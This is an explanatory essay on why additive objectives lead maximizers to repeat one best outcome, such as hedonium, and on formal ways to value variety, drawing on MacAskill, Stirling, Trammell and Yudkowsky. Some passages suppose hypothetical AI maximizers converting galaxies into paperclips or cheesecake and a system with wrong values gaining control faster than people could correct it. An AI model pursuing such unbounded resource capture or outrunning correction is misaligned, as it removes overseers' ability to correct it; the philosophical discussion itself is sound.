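# Why maximizers repeat one best outcome, and formal ways to value variety

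## Objectives, kinds of outcome and what counts as variety

Many theories of value and methods of optimization assign a number to each thing that might exist, add up the numbers, and rank outcomes by the total. An agent that wants the largest total from a fixed stock of resources will find the use that yields the most per unit and put everything into it. On such a view, the best outcome is one pattern, repeated as often as the resources permit. Philosophers call the extreme case hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resource. A consistent maximizer of pleasure would fill the universe with it.

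Several philosophers find that outcome impoverished, even though they grant that every copy in it is excellent. Will MacAskill calls this the Monoculture Problem in *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft paper from the research organisation Forethought. A monoculture is a world made up almost entirely of copies of one kind of thing, or of a very few kinds. MacAskill compares two worlds of the same size. In one, a vast number of people lead very good lives that are all unlike one another. In the other, everyone lives an exact copy of the best of those lives. Most formal ways of ranking populations put the world of copies first, because everyone in it is as well off as the best-off person in the varied world. MacAskill thinks the varied world is better. Anyone who agrees has to specify a better objective, and that requires a more precise definition of "variety" than ordinary usage provides.

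### Objectives, budgets, kinds and tokens

An objective is a function that assigns a number to each outcome, and an agent tries to make that number as large as possible. An outcome here is a whole state of the world, including the parts the agent's choice doesn't affect. The budget is the limit on what the agent can bring about, such as a sum of money or a quantity of matter. Without a budget, the agent would never have to give up some of one good thing to get more of another.

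*Types and Tokens*, Liebesman's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a note that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains four word tokens, or instances, but only two kinds of word. The philosopher C. S. Peirce drew this distinction in 1906, using "type" for what is here called a kind. Variety depends on kinds rather than on the number of tokens, so a factory that builds only Honda Civics can double its output without adding to the variety of cars.

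The distinction between types and tokens leaves open how finely to divide things into types. Three Civics in three colours count as one type of car or three, depending on whether colour matters. The distinction also leaves open whether tokens of the same type must be equally good. In Forethought's framework they can differ in value, because how well off someone is is not part of the type of life or experience they have.

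### How value grows with quantity

The marginal value of a token is the amount it adds to total value, given what already exists. Value is linear in quantity when every token adds the same amount. If n tokens are worth 10n, each adds 10. Value is concave when each further token of a kind adds less than the one before. If n tokens are worth 10√n, the first adds 10, the second about 4.1 and the hundredth about 0.5. Value is convex when each further token adds more than the one before. If n tokens are worth n², the first adds 1, the second 3 and the hundredth 199.

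Convex value favours concentrating on one kind even when the kinds are equally good. If each of two kinds is worth the square of its count, ten units of one kind score 100, while five of each score 50.

Only some concave functions have an upper limit. The square root of n grows without limit as n increases, but x/(x + 1), which Forethought uses in a toy model, never reaches 1. It equals 0.5 when x is 1 and 0.75 when x is 3. If value follows a function of this shape, adding more of the same thing can never raise the total value above a fixed limit.

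### Adding over places and adding over kinds

An objective is additive over places if the value of a world is the sum of the values of its parts, each judged independently. The parts may be planets, rooms or single units of resource. An objective is additive over kinds if the value of a world is the sum of the values of the kinds in it, where each kind's value depends only on how many tokens of that kind the world contains. A linear objective is additive in both ways. The sum of the square roots of the counts of each kind is additive over kinds but not over places.

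Suppose two planets can each hold one token, either an A or a B, and the score is the square root of the number of As plus the square root of the number of Bs. One of each scores 2, while two As score √2, or about 1.41. An A on the second planet therefore adds 1 if the first planet holds a B but only 0.41 if the first holds an A, so no single number can represent what it adds in both cases.

Diminishing returns can move the monoculture out of first place if they apply to each kind separately, as when we take the square root of each kind's count. Taking the square root of a world's total value instead leaves the monoculture first, because the largest total also has the largest square root.

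Square-root objectives violate separability, the condition that parts of the world shared by two options never affect which option is better. Suppose n copies of A are worth 10√n and n copies of B are worth 9√n. In an empty universe, a first A adds 10 and a first B adds 9, so it is better to create A. If a distant galaxy already contains one A, another A adds only about 4.1 while a first B still adds 9, so it is better to create B. Many people find it odd that distant things nobody can affect should bear on what to do here. Forethought accepts this oddity as a consequence of the intuition that variety matters, arguing that variety consists in things differing from one another, so no part of a world can be judged varied on its own.

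Adding up the value of each kind separately treats any two kinds as wholly distinct. If B is almost a copy of A, a world full of As should gain little from a B, but a sum with separate terms for A and B cannot represent that.

### How many, how evenly, how different

Diversity is a property of a group rather than of its individual members. Baum and Owe (2024) observe in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* that it makes no sense to ask how diverse a frog is, unless the question is about something like the microorganisms in its gut. It does make sense to ask how diverse a frog and a human are together.

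Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, compared how fields from ecology to energy policy use the word "diversity" and found the same three properties recurring, which Stirling calls variety, balance and disparity. Since "variety" is also the everyday word for diversity as a whole, it is clearer to call them the number of kinds, how evenly the kinds are represented, and how different they are from one another. Increasing any one of these while holding the other two fixed increases diversity.

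None of these properties is enough to measure diversity alone. The number of kinds can mislead, because twenty species of beetle make a less diverse community than a somewhat smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. The degree of difference can mislead too. An electricity supply that gets 90% of its power from one of three very different sources may reasonably count as less diverse than one that draws equally on three more similar sources. The number of kinds also depends on who lists them. Stirling contrasts a supply split equally between lignite, brown coal, oil and gas with one split between coal, nuclear and renewable energy. The first supply is less diverse despite having more categories, and lignite and brown coal are close to being the same fuel.

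Difference is the hardest of the three to define. The usual approach gives each pair of kinds a number for how different they are (a distance) or how alike they are (a similarity). Van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, uses words and letters to show that these pairwise numbers can miss differences in diversity. In the example, three equally common words have three letters each. They use seven different letters in total if all three share one letter and nothing else, but only six if each pair shares a different letter. In both cases, any two words have one letter in common out of five, so the pairwise similarities are the same, yet the collection with seven letters is arguably more diverse.

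*Diversity and interdisciplinarity* (Leydesdorff, 2018) measures each component separately on a scale from zero to one. But an objective has to return a single number, so someone must decide how to weight evenness against difference. Stirling doubts that any one set of weights could be uniquely right, and recommends trying several to see how much the result changes.

### Variety for its own sake and variety for its effects

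Variety has instrumental value when it serves some further end. A mixed box of tools, for example, is useful because different jobs need different tools. Much of the case for diversity in public life is instrumental. The benefits Stirling lists are protection against surprise, stimulus to innovation, and escape from being locked into one technology. In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reports that Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen make a similar case for diversity of moral outlook, arguing that a society gets more kinds of good work done when its members care intensely about different things.

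Uncertainty about value is another reason to produce different things, and it is easily mistaken for a love of variety. Someone who cannot tell which of two things is worth having may sensibly hedge by producing some of each, but would stop hedging once they knew.

To test whether variety also has value in itself, philosophers imagine cases where it has no further effects and ask whether they still prefer it. Schwitzgebel imagines a planet on the far side of the galaxy that we will never see or touch, and hopes it is full of different creatures with different opinions. Baum and Owe imagine a capsule that will be the only thing to survive the destruction of the universe. Given a choice between three cups, three balls, three shoes, or one of each, they would put one of each in it, and they judge that a second cup would add less than the first. They give the same answer when the objects are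 a "blargh", a "criftula" and a "dombit", about which we know only that they differ.

These writers present their views as intuitions. Schwitzgebel says that the post contains no argument for its starting point. The intuition also weakens or reverses for bad things. Baum and Owe tentatively think that three people in the same kind of agony would be better than three in different kinds, and MacAskill leans the same way about a hell of identical torments. *The Reified Referent*, a reply to MacAskill on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the claim that variety is intrinsically valuable. It grants that variety may be useful, but denies that a change can make a world better if no individual gains from it.

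Readers can't tell from an objective's formula whether its author values variety for its effects or for itself. Stirling writes the value of a system as the total performance of its elements plus a diversity term, weighted by a coefficient. The diversity term may stand for useful effects that the performance total leaves out. If the total already includes every effect, only someone who values variety for itself has a reason to keep the term.

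### The three-kinds example

Suppose an agent has 100 units of resource to divide as it likes among three kinds of outcome, A, B and C. Each unit makes one token of one kind. A token of A is worth 10, a token of B 9 and a token of C 8. The distance between A and B is 0.1, and the distance between C and either of them is 1. Similarity is one minus distance, so A and B have a similarity of 0.9, and C has a similarity of 0 to both. For example, A and B could be the pleasure of hearing the same symphony in two good recordings, and C the pleasure of a long walk. The values 10, 9 and 8 already include every effect that a token has on anything else, so the agent has no instrumental reason to mix kinds.

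If the agent uses a, b and c units for the three kinds, where a + b + c = 100, the linear objective is 10a + 9b + 8c. Its maximum is 1,000, reached by using all 100 units for A. An even split among the three kinds gives 900.

| World | Number of kinds | How even | How different | Linear total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 A | 1 | – | – | 1,000 |
| 98 A, 1 B, 1 C | 3 | very uneven | one close pair, C far from both | 997 |
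| 50 A, 50 B | 2 | even | 0.1 apart | 950 |
| 50 A, 50 C | 2 | even | 1 apart | 900 |
| A third each | 3 | even | one close pair, C far from both | 900 |
| 100 B | 1 | – | – | 900 |

Three of these worlds tie at 900, including a monoculture of the second-best kind, so the linear objective gives that monoculture the same score as the even split. The table also shows how much each component of diversity lowers the total. Including all three kinds lowers it by only 3 points, if one token of each is enough. Splitting the world evenly between A and its near-copy B lowers it by 50. Splitting it evenly between two dissimilar kinds lowers it by 100, because the only kind unlike A is also the least valuable.

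How much other value to give up for variety is a separate question, and even people who value variety disagree about it. In an earlier preprint, *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, Baum and Owe (2022) ask what to request from a genie that could rearrange the whole cosmos. One of them would use diversity only to break ties between otherwise equally good outcomes, while the other would give it a small weight of its own. In the three-kinds example, a tiebreaker would have no effect, because no other outcome matches the 1,000 from 100 units of A. A small weight might lead to a few tokens of C, or none, depending on the diversity measure it multiplies.

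Every objective in the sections that follow faces the same 100 units and the same three kinds.

### A varied world and a lottery between uniform ones

An agent could also toss a fair coin and make 100 units of A if it lands heads or 100 units of C if it lands tails. A and C have equal chances before the toss, but the resulting world contains only one kind. This is a lottery between uniform worlds, which differs from a varied world containing several kinds at once.

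The linear objective hides the difference. The lottery has an expected value of half of 1,000 plus half of 800, which is 900, and the world with 50 units of A and 50 of C is worth 900 as well. Now score the kinds by 10√a + 9√b + 8√c. The lottery yields 100 or 80, for an average of 90, while the mixed world scores about 127. (Whether a rational agent could have reason to prefer the lottery itself is a question for the discussion of coherence.)

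A mixed world and a coin toss between two uniform worlds are easy to confuse because the same fractions describe both. "One half A, one half C" can mean a world that is half A and half C, or an even chance of a world with only As or a world with only Cs. In *Diversity*, a handbook chapter on the economics of the subject, Nehring and Puppe note a similar ambiguity in conservation, where a distribution over sets of species can give either the probability that each set survives or how often it occurs. A diversity score computed only from these fractions is the same for the coin toss and the mixed world, although everyone who lives after the toss will find only As or only Cs.

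## Why an additive objective repeats its best option

In the three-kinds example, making only As yields 1,000. Every other plan yields less, because moving any unit from something else to making As raises the total.

### The exchange argument

Suppose each token of a kind yields value v and uses c units of a resource. The kind's rate is v/c, its value per unit of resource. If a plan gives an amount x of the resource to a kind whose rate is below the highest available, that amount can be moved to a kind with the highest rate. The move uses no extra resource and raises the total value by x times the difference between the two rates, so the original plan was not optimal. If a single kind has the highest rate, every optimal plan therefore gives it all of the resource.

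Each token in the three-kinds example uses one unit, so moving a unit from B to A adds 1 and moving a unit from C to A adds 2. The agent makes only A however small A's lead is, so it would make no B even if B were worth 9.999. The resource can also be probability instead of matter. An agent that divides probability among possible answers to maximize its average reward will put it all on the best answer, and a similar concentration appears in trained models.

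The resources a token uses matter as much as its value. If a token of A took two units of resource, 100 units would make only 50 As, worth 500, so the agent would make 100 Bs, worth 900, instead. The kind it repeats may use few resources and be worth far less than the best single thing it could make.

If tokens come only in whole numbers, part of the budget can be left over. If a token of A took three units and was worth 30, the best use of 100 units would be 33 As and one B, which would use the last unit. As the budget grows, such leftovers become a negligible share of the world.

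### Two scarce resources

Agents usually face more than one limit. Suppose an agent has 100 units of matter and 150 of energy. A token of A, worth 10, takes 1 unit of matter and 2 of energy, while a token of C, worth 8, takes 1 of each. If the agent makes only As, it runs out of energy after 75, for a total value of 750. If it makes only Cs, it runs out of matter after 100, for a total of 800. If it makes 50 of each, it uses up both resources and gets a total of 900.

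We can show that no plan totals more than 900 by assigning a value of 6 to each unit of matter and 2 to each unit of energy. The inputs to an A are then worth 6 + 4 = 10 and the inputs to a C are worth 6 + 2 = 8, so each token is worth exactly as much as its inputs. A plan's total therefore equals the value of the inputs it uses, which can't exceed the value of the whole stock, 600 + 300 = 900.

This is a linear program, a problem in which the objective and the limits are all weighted sums. The textbook chapter *Theory of Linear Programming* proves that any linear program with an optimum has one with no more nonzero quantities than constraints. Leftover matter and leftover energy count as quantities, so each limit the agent doesn't reach uses up one of the nonzero quantities allowed. Some optimal plan therefore uses no more kinds than it has binding constraints, which are the limits it reaches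 exactly.

The proof extends the exchange argument. If a plan uses more kinds than it has binding constraints, the agent can make more of some kinds and less of others, in fixed proportions, without changing how much it uses of any binding resource. Either this shift or its reverse leaves total value at least as high. The agent keeps shifting in that direction until one kind drops to zero or a spare resource runs out, then repeats the process until the number of kinds is within the limit.

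With two limits, two kinds are enough to reach the best total, even if there are a million to choose from. When the economist George Stigler looked for the cheapest diet that would meet nine nutritional requirements, he considered 77 foods, but his answer contained only wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans.

Variety that comes from scarcity depends on how much of each resource the agent has. With 200 units of energy the agent would make 100 As, and with 100 units it would make 100 Cs. If it could convert energy into matter one for one, the two limits would become one. The agent would turn 25 units of energy into matter and make 125 Cs, worth 1,000.

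B can also displace the mixture of A and C. Suppose a B takes 1 unit of matter and 1.5 of energy. At the prices above, its inputs are worth 9, the same as the B itself, so 100 Bs score 900 and tie with the mixture. If a B were worth 9.1, 100 Bs would score 910 and the best world would again be a monoculture.

### Exact ties and convex value

When the best options tie, an additive objective allows variety but doesn't favour it. If A and C were both worth 10 per unit, every way of dividing 100 units between them would score 1,000, so the agent could choose any of them. It would have a reason to prefer a mix only if it used diversity as a tiebreaker, as one of the two researchers Baum and Owe would.

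Small differences break most ties between options, but an objective can also ignore a feature altogether. An agent that counts only paperclips is indifferent to their colour, so its paperclips might come in many colours. But if one colour takes even slightly fewer resources to make, the agent will make them all that colour.

A convex objective favors concentration even more strongly. If the score is 10a² + 9b² + 8c², 100 As score 100,000, while 50 As and 50 Cs score 45,000. The even split loses 55% of the maximum, compared with 10% under the linear objective. Even if two kinds had equal coefficients, a mix of them would score less than 100 of either one, whereas under the linear objective it would score the same.

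Convex value can also trap an agent in the wrong monoculture. A world of 100 Cs scores 80,000. Replacing one C with an A lowers the score to 78,418, so an agent that changes one unit at a time would stay with C.

### When the premises fail

The exchange argument assumes that units of resource are interchangeable, that returns are constant, that units don't affect one another's value, and that the agent knows which use is best. Without these assumptions, the best world may be mixed, though it may be less varied than it looks.

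Suppose half the units of resource are on cold planets, where an A is worth 6, a B is worth 5 and a C is still worth 8. The best plan puts 50 As on the warm planets and 50 Cs on the cold ones, for a total of 900. The agent now makes two kinds of thing because the resources are no longer interchangeable, but each type of planet still holds only one kind.

Now suppose that all planets are alike but crowding reduces the value of each A after the fortieth to 7. The agent makes 40 As and then switches to B, for a total of 940. It never makes a C, the only kind that differs much from A. When returns diminish, the agent moves to the next most valuable kind, even if that kind is almost a copy of the first.

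Interaction between units can make a mixture better than either kind alone. If each A gains 5 from being next to its own C, a pair is worth 23, while two As are worth 20. But the exchange argument now applies to pairs, so the best world is the same pair repeated fifty times, which scores 1,150. The same is true of larger groups, such as villages. If villages don't affect each other's value, an additive maximizer will build the best possible village over and over. To rule out repetition at every scale, interactions have to span the whole world, as they do when an objective takes the square root of each kind's total count.

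### Convex costs and mediocre experiences

Returns can also diminish within a single experience. *The potatium shockwave* (Trammell, 2019) considers total hedonic utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. Its followers are usually pictured sending out self-replicating robots to fill the universe with hedonium. Trammell argues that the resources needed to create experiences rise convexly, so each further improvement takes more than the last. Robots that fully optimized every planet would therefore produce less total welfare than robots that created mediocre experiences.

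As a simple model, suppose it takes 1 unit of resource to occupy a site and another q²/100 units to create an experience of quality q there. Value per unit of resource is then q/(1 + q²/100), which is highest when q is 10. With 100 units, the robots can create 50 experiences of quality 10, worth 500 in total, or 20 experiences of quality 20, worth 400.

Convex costs on their own change which experience the robots repeat, but the winning world in this model is just as uniform as the one it replaces. They even favor equal quality across sites. Raising one site to quality 8 and another to quality 12 takes 2.08 units, while raising both to quality 10 takes 2 units and gives the same total value. Trammell describes the result as a mix of mediocre experiences, and a mix could arise if some planets cost more to improve than others.

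Trammell adds that robots with a finite amount of time would generally optimize more, because expansion through space has diminishing returns. In the model, if occupying a site takes 4 units instead of 1, the best quality rises from 10 to 20. Robots that could not upgrade their earlier sites might leave behind experiences ranging from simple to elaborate. Under Forethought's framework, these would differ in quality but not in kind. An increase in the resources needed can lead to different kinds only if it depends on the number of tokens of a kind, as in the crowding example.

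### Exploring first, then repeating

An agent that doesn't know the best use of its resources has a reason to try several. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), in *In Praise of Boredom*, describes how this might work for a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical agent whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would put some resources into looking for better methods and the rest into gathering materials and making paperclips, always repeating the best method found so far. As further research yielded less, it would shift time from thinking to making paperclips.

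In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an agent that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies. It might use up one galaxy, a billionth of its resources, trying every plausible recipe without making the same cheesecake twice. Once it no longer expected any worthwhile improvement, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found. They offer this as a simplified example rather than a forecast.

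Yudkowsky thinks human boredom works differently. People tire of replaying one level of a video game, even if the colours change slightly each time, but they don't tire of breathing. Evolution may have given us boredom because it made our ancestors explore, but we now want novelty for its own sake. One reader of the essay objected that plenty of people happily play *Mario Kart* thousands of times. This is a fair objection to Yudkowsky's description of people, but it doesn't affect the argument about paperclips.

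Critics reply that nearly any capable agent would develop something like boredom, whatever its goal. An agent that keeps doing the same thing will miss better methods, so one that has to do science or build spacecraft has good reason to avoid repeating work. On this view, human boredom approximates efficient search. They also expect the search to last a very long time, because expanding through a galaxy would require experiments on an enormous scale.

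Both sides expect the agent to explore, but they disagree about whether it would eventually stop exploring and start repeating. Mathematicians study a simple version of the choice between exploring and repeating, called the bandit problem after "one-armed bandit" slot machines. A gambler faces several levers with unknown payoffs, and each pull brings a reward and some information.

Gittins and Jones found in 1974 that if the pulls never end and rewards are steadily discounted, the gambler can calculate a separate number for each lever and should always pull the lever with the highest one. *The Gittins Index* (2025) explains this number by comparing the uncertain lever with an alternative whose payoff is known. A lever that might turn out to be very good can be worth trying even if its expected payoff on the next pull is lower, so the gambler explores without valuing novelty for its own sake.

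According to the survey *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), Kelly showed in 1981 that the best policy with discounting explores at first, gradually explores less, and eventually chooses the same lever every time. That lever may be the worse one, because a gambler who discounts later rewards can reasonably stop exploring before finding out which lever is better.

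The survey also covers a simpler strategy, in which the gambler tries two levers equally often for a while and then commits to one. Cheng and colleagues found in 2003 that with T pulls in total, and every payoff rate equally likely at the start, the best trial period approaches √(2T) as T grows. A gambler with more pulls should therefore explore for longer but use a smaller share of the pulls to do it, about 200 out of 20,000 (1%) compared with about 2,000 out of 2 million (0.1%).

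Experiments with learning agents give some support to both sides. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a language model to choose among three levers for reward alone, with no bonus for novelty. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, the model scored 0.70 when the payoffs stayed the same for 30 rounds on average, but only 0.04 when they changed every round. It also did no better than chance when its memory was very short.

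So the model explored without any built-in curiosity, as the critics would expect. But in another test its choices were nearly random at first and became more predictable with experience, which fits Yudkowsky's account. The training data came from random play, so the experiment doesn't show that a purely reward-seeking agent would have collected that data by itself.

### When another search is worth the cost

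Suppose a search reduces total value by 2 and has a 1% chance of finding a 5% improvement on a use worth 10 per unit of resource. A success would add 0.5 to the value of each remaining unit, so the average gain is 0.005 per unit, and searching is worthwhile only while more than 400 units remain. In the three-kinds example, the agent has 100 units and would give up 2 to gain 0.5 on average, so it should start making As immediately. With 10,000 units, it would gain 50 on average and should search.

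How long the agent keeps searching depends on whether the discoveries run out. At the start, a fifth of a unit of resource yields two units of value. Suppose each search always used that fifth of a unit, the odds of a discovery stayed at 1%, and the improvements compounded. The agent would then keep searching until only about 400 units of resource were left, however many it had at first, and the critics would be right that exploration takes up most of its history.

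But those odds are unlikely to last. At those odds, around 14,200 searches would produce about 142 successes and make every unit a thousand times as valuable, using less than 3,000 units of resource. Physical limits would presumably make further improvements harder to find. If the odds fall, an agent with a billion units should stop searching once the chance of a 5% improvement drops below about 4 in a billion. Ten million searches would use only 0.2% of its resources, leaving 99.8% for copies of the best thing it had found.

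Search could continue indefinitely if the world kept changing, for instance because rivals adapted to each new method. Even then, the agent might vary only its methods. A paperclip maximizer could keep inventing new ways to mine iron and still make identical paperclips.

An agent might also come to value exploration for itself. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training could turn a useful strategy into one of an AI's final goals, much as evolution did with human boredom. Such an agent might give up some paperclips for novelty, but its objective would no longer be to maximize the number of paperclips. They doubt that an agent without this taste would choose to acquire it, since pursuing novelty for its own sake would leave fewer resources for its existing goal. In *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, they similarly argue that a maximizer of titanium cubes need not get tired of cubes,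 because making them doesn't require the agent to care about having fun.

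## A universe filled with copies of one optimal pattern

A universe full of copies of something good is harder to reject than one full of titanium cubes, which hardly anyone thinks are worth having. Some people regard it as the best possible outcome, and others think any objective that recommends it must be wrong.

### Hedonium and related terms

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, introduced the word "hedonium" in a March 2012 blog post, *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* Shulman imagined very efficient computers running emulations of animal nervous systems. Hardware that produced the most pleasure per unit of energy would be hedonium, and hardware that produced the most pain would be dolorium. By default, Shulman expected the two to be equally efficient. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Hedonium* uses the word for an arrangement of the universe's resources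 that is optimal for producing pleasurable experience, citing Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) for this definition.

"Orgasmium" is an older transhumanist word for matter in a constant state of bliss, and writers mostly use it mockingly. "Utilitronium" sometimes means the same as hedonium, but it can also mean matter arranged to produce as much as possible of whatever a utilitarian ultimately values. For someone who values satisfying preferences, it would be arranged to satisfy as many of them as possible. Theories that value something other than pleasure can therefore also lead to a universe of copies.

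Knutsson (2017), replying to Shulman, points out that the pattern with the most pleasure per joule need not have the most intense pleasure. Knutsson also doubts that "pleasure per joule" means anything until someone defines a unit of pleasure. It would be just as hard to say whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. Some theorists use the smallest difference in pleasure that a subject can notice as the unit, but engineers might then build hardware that goes through an enormous number of such differences without seeming to feel more than a human does.

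If there is no such unit, the values 10, 9 and 8 in the three-kinds example can't stand for amounts of pleasure, and there is no fact about which pattern would be hedonium. But this wouldn't protect variety, because an agent that adopted a definite unit, however badly chosen, would still repeat whatever scored highest on it.

### Accepting or rejecting the outcome

The philosopher Toby Ord objected to negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering, arguing that its consistent followers would support destroying the world. Pearce replied in *Social Media Unsorted Postings* that consistent classical utilitarians are no safer, because they would have to convert everyone's matter and energy into utilitronium, erasing the people, their memories and human civilisation.

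Some people think this would be worth it. A passage in Qualia Computing's *Low-Dose Ibogaine for Hedonic Tone Augmentation* asks whether anyone would, or should, want an ecstasy far more intense than the best orgasm to stop. If not, the passage suggests, seeing the history of life as a series of stepping-stones towards it may not be outrageous. The passage adds that, for the foreseeable future, even strict classical utilitarians must aim for a gentler bliss that still varies with the person's surroundings.

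Defenders can also explain why the idea repels us. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, artificial bliss disgusts us because the closest things we know, such as drugs and pornography, are shallow. A better version might combine the joy of a first child's birth with the excitement Einstein felt on glimpsing relativity. The review then suggests an entirely different combination for the afternoon. A reader who likes that day may be responding partly to the change from one combination to the other. A hedonium universe would leave out that change unless the two combinations were exactly equally efficient.

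Defenders can add that the repetition bores only the person imagining it, since no copy knows about the others. Each copy is having the best experience its resources could produce, so making the universe more varied would mean replacing some of those experiences with worse ones.

People who reject hedonium may be objecting to bliss without knowledge, friendship or achievement, rather than to repetition. That objection doesn't apply if each copy is a whole life full of these things. The remaining objection is that maximizing an additive objective would mean giving up every other kind of good life for one that is only slightly better.

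### One experience replayed forever

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost every human value but isn't bothered by repetition, so it replays one highly optimized experience for the rest of time. Another mind in the essay enjoys feelings of discovery and friendship but has no real discoveries or friends. Yudkowsky concludes that leaving out a single dimension of human value can make the future worthless. *In Praise of Boredom* names boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three values whose loss would do the most damage.

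Yudkowsky expects readers to see that the replay is bad and offers little argument for that view. He focuses on whether anything would prevent it, and he thinks no cosmic standard would correct a mind that lacked boredom.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, replies that the examples are too extreme. Grace compares leaving boredom out of a description of human values to leaving the nostrils out of a description of a face. Modern machine learning doesn't leave out nostrils, and a system that learned about flourishing from many examples might come similarly close. A hundred people who spent a hundred years describing human values by hand might also do well. Grace adds that mistakes would become permanent only if a system with the wrong values gained control faster than people could correct it. Grace doubts that we would end up with the replay, but nothing in this reply defends it as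 a good outcome.

In a blog post answering comments on his draft, MacAskill argues that the target is narrower than Grace suggests. If variety matters in roughly the way he proposes, even a joyful and highly diverse future could capture only a small fraction of the possible value, for example if every life in it were inspired by human life and none were alien.

How much value a mistake loses depends on what the agent's values leave out. Suppose there are 10,000 completely distinct kinds, n tokens of any kind are worth 10√n, and an agent has enough resources to make a million tokens. An even spread over all the kinds scores 1,000,000. An agent that doesn't value variety and makes only one kind scores 10,000, or 1% of that. An agent that values variety but overlooks one kind scores about 999,950, and one that overlooks three quarters of the kinds still scores 500,000. On these assumptions,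 Yudkowsky is right about leaving out the preference for variety altogether, but smaller omissions lose much less value. They would lose more if the value of each kind had a ceiling and the agent had enough resources to come close to it.

Monoculture could arise without a single powerful maximizer if many beings each look for the best life for themselves and converge on the same one. MacAskill suggests that variety could then be a moral public good, meaning that the beings might all prefer that different groups live very differently, even though each would choose the popular life if deciding individually.

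### Variety and Homogeneity

MacAskill compares a varied world with a world that contains only copies of the varied world's best life. Every life in both worlds is very good, so the worry about shallow pleasure doesn't apply. Forethought calls the two worlds Variety and Homogeneity, and stipulates that the best lives in Variety are only modestly better than the worst.

MacAskill notes that societies haven't yet faced a clear choice between variety and welfare, because institutions that enforced uniformity usually also made people worse off. Digital minds could change this, because someone could search for the mind that gets the most welfare from given resources and then copy it perfectly.

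Total utilitarians must prefer Homogeneity, but so must anyone who accepts two much weaker principles. Pareto is the principle that if two worlds contain the same people, and everyone is at least as well off in one as in the other and someone is better off, then that world is better. Anonymity is the principle that two worlds with the same number of people at each level of welfare are equally good. MacAskill's derivation uses a third world, Variety*, which has the same kinds of life as Variety but raises all of them to the welfare of the best. With three people and the values from the three-kinds example, the worlds look like this:

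| World | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | A life, welfare 10 | B life, welfare 9 | C life, welfare 8 |
| Variety* | A life, welfare 10 | B life, welfare 10 | C life, welfare 10 |
| Homogeneity | A life, welfare 10 | A life, welfare 10 | A life, welfare 10 |

1. Variety* contains the same people as Variety. Two of them are better off and nobody is worse off, so by Pareto, Variety* is better than Variety.
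2. Variety* and Homogeneity both contain three people at welfare 10, so by Anonymity they are equally good.
3. A world exactly as good as something better than Variety is itself better than Variety. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

The result doesn't assume that total welfare is what matters, because no step adds up welfare. Homogeneity also has higher average welfare (10 against 9), a better-off worst-off person (10 against 8) and perfect equality. An objective that depends only on welfare levels can't take into account that the three lives in Variety* are different. According to Forethought, any such view must either favor Homogeneity or treat the two worlds as incomparable.

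MacAskill replaces both principles with versions that apply only when the kinds of life stay the same. The first step still works, because Variety* improves the B and C lives without changing what kind they are. The second step fails. Variety* and Homogeneity contain different kinds of life, so the restricted form of Anonymity doesn't apply to them.

Whether we must also reject Pareto depends on whether the same people live in both worlds. If Homogeneity and Variety contain different people, Pareto can't compare them directly, and rejecting Anonymity is enough to avoid the conclusion. If the same three people could live either set of lives, Pareto alone implies that Homogeneity is better, since Persons 2 and 3 gain and Person 1 loses nothing. The philosopher Elliott Thornley raises this version of the problem, which comes up again in the case for varied lives.

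### The wonderful moment that never happens

MacAskill gives four arguments for thinking that Variety is better. The first describes a moment of love or insight so wonderful that you would give up years of ordinary happiness for it. Another moment is very slightly better and takes the same resources to produce, so the world consists of near-endless repetitions of that one. The moment of love or insight never happens, which feels to MacAskill like a tremendous loss.

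Critics answer that new experiences usually teach us something or keep us from getting bored, and that we still value them out of habit when they do neither. The wish to hedge when we are unsure what is valuable could produce the same feeling. MacAskill accepts that variety is often useful and hedging often wise, but still finds Homogeneity worse after allowing for both. This restates the intuition without ruling out the critics' explanation, since people may still favor variety out of habit even when told that a moment has no further effects.

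Even if we trust the feeling of loss, it supports only a small amount of variety, and an even mix would need a different argument. If the missing moment happened just once, the complaint that it never happens would no longer apply. In the three-kinds example, 98 As, one B and one C would be enough, and including the B and the C would lower the total by 3 points out of 1,000.

The idea that a world should contain many kinds of good things is very old. The historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy called one form of it the principle of plenitude and traced it back to Plato. Thomas Aquinas held that although an angel is better than a stone, a universe with both is better than one with angels alone. Leibniz says in section 124 of the *Theodicy* (1710) that it would be unreasonable to fill a library with a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil. Franz Brentano later held that, other things equal, two different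 goods make a better whole than two goods of the same kind.

Some of these writers weren't choosing between Variety and Homogeneity. An omnipotent God doesn't have to give up an angel to make a stone, and even an additive objective favors adding stones to a fixed number of angels if stones have any positive value. A thousand copies of Virgil make a poor library partly because a reader needs only one. Brentano's principle comes closer to giving variety intrinsic value, but it compares goods that are otherwise equal, so it doesn't determine how much welfare to give up for a mixture.

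### Variety within a life and across lives

Suppose you could live for an extremely long time, and could either have a wide range of wonderful experiences or repeat the single best one without ever getting bored. MacAskill expects most people to choose the range. The philosophers C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare proposed judging an outcome by imagining that you had to live through every life in it. By that test, if you would want variety in your own long life, you should also want it across the lives in a world.

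One critic removes memory from the example. If you forgot the amazing experience each time you had it, and could then choose between having it again and having something a bit less amazing, you might well choose the amazing one every time. The preference for a varied life may therefore depend on remembering its earlier parts. Separate people don't share memories, so the case without memory is arguably the better guide to whether variety across people matters.
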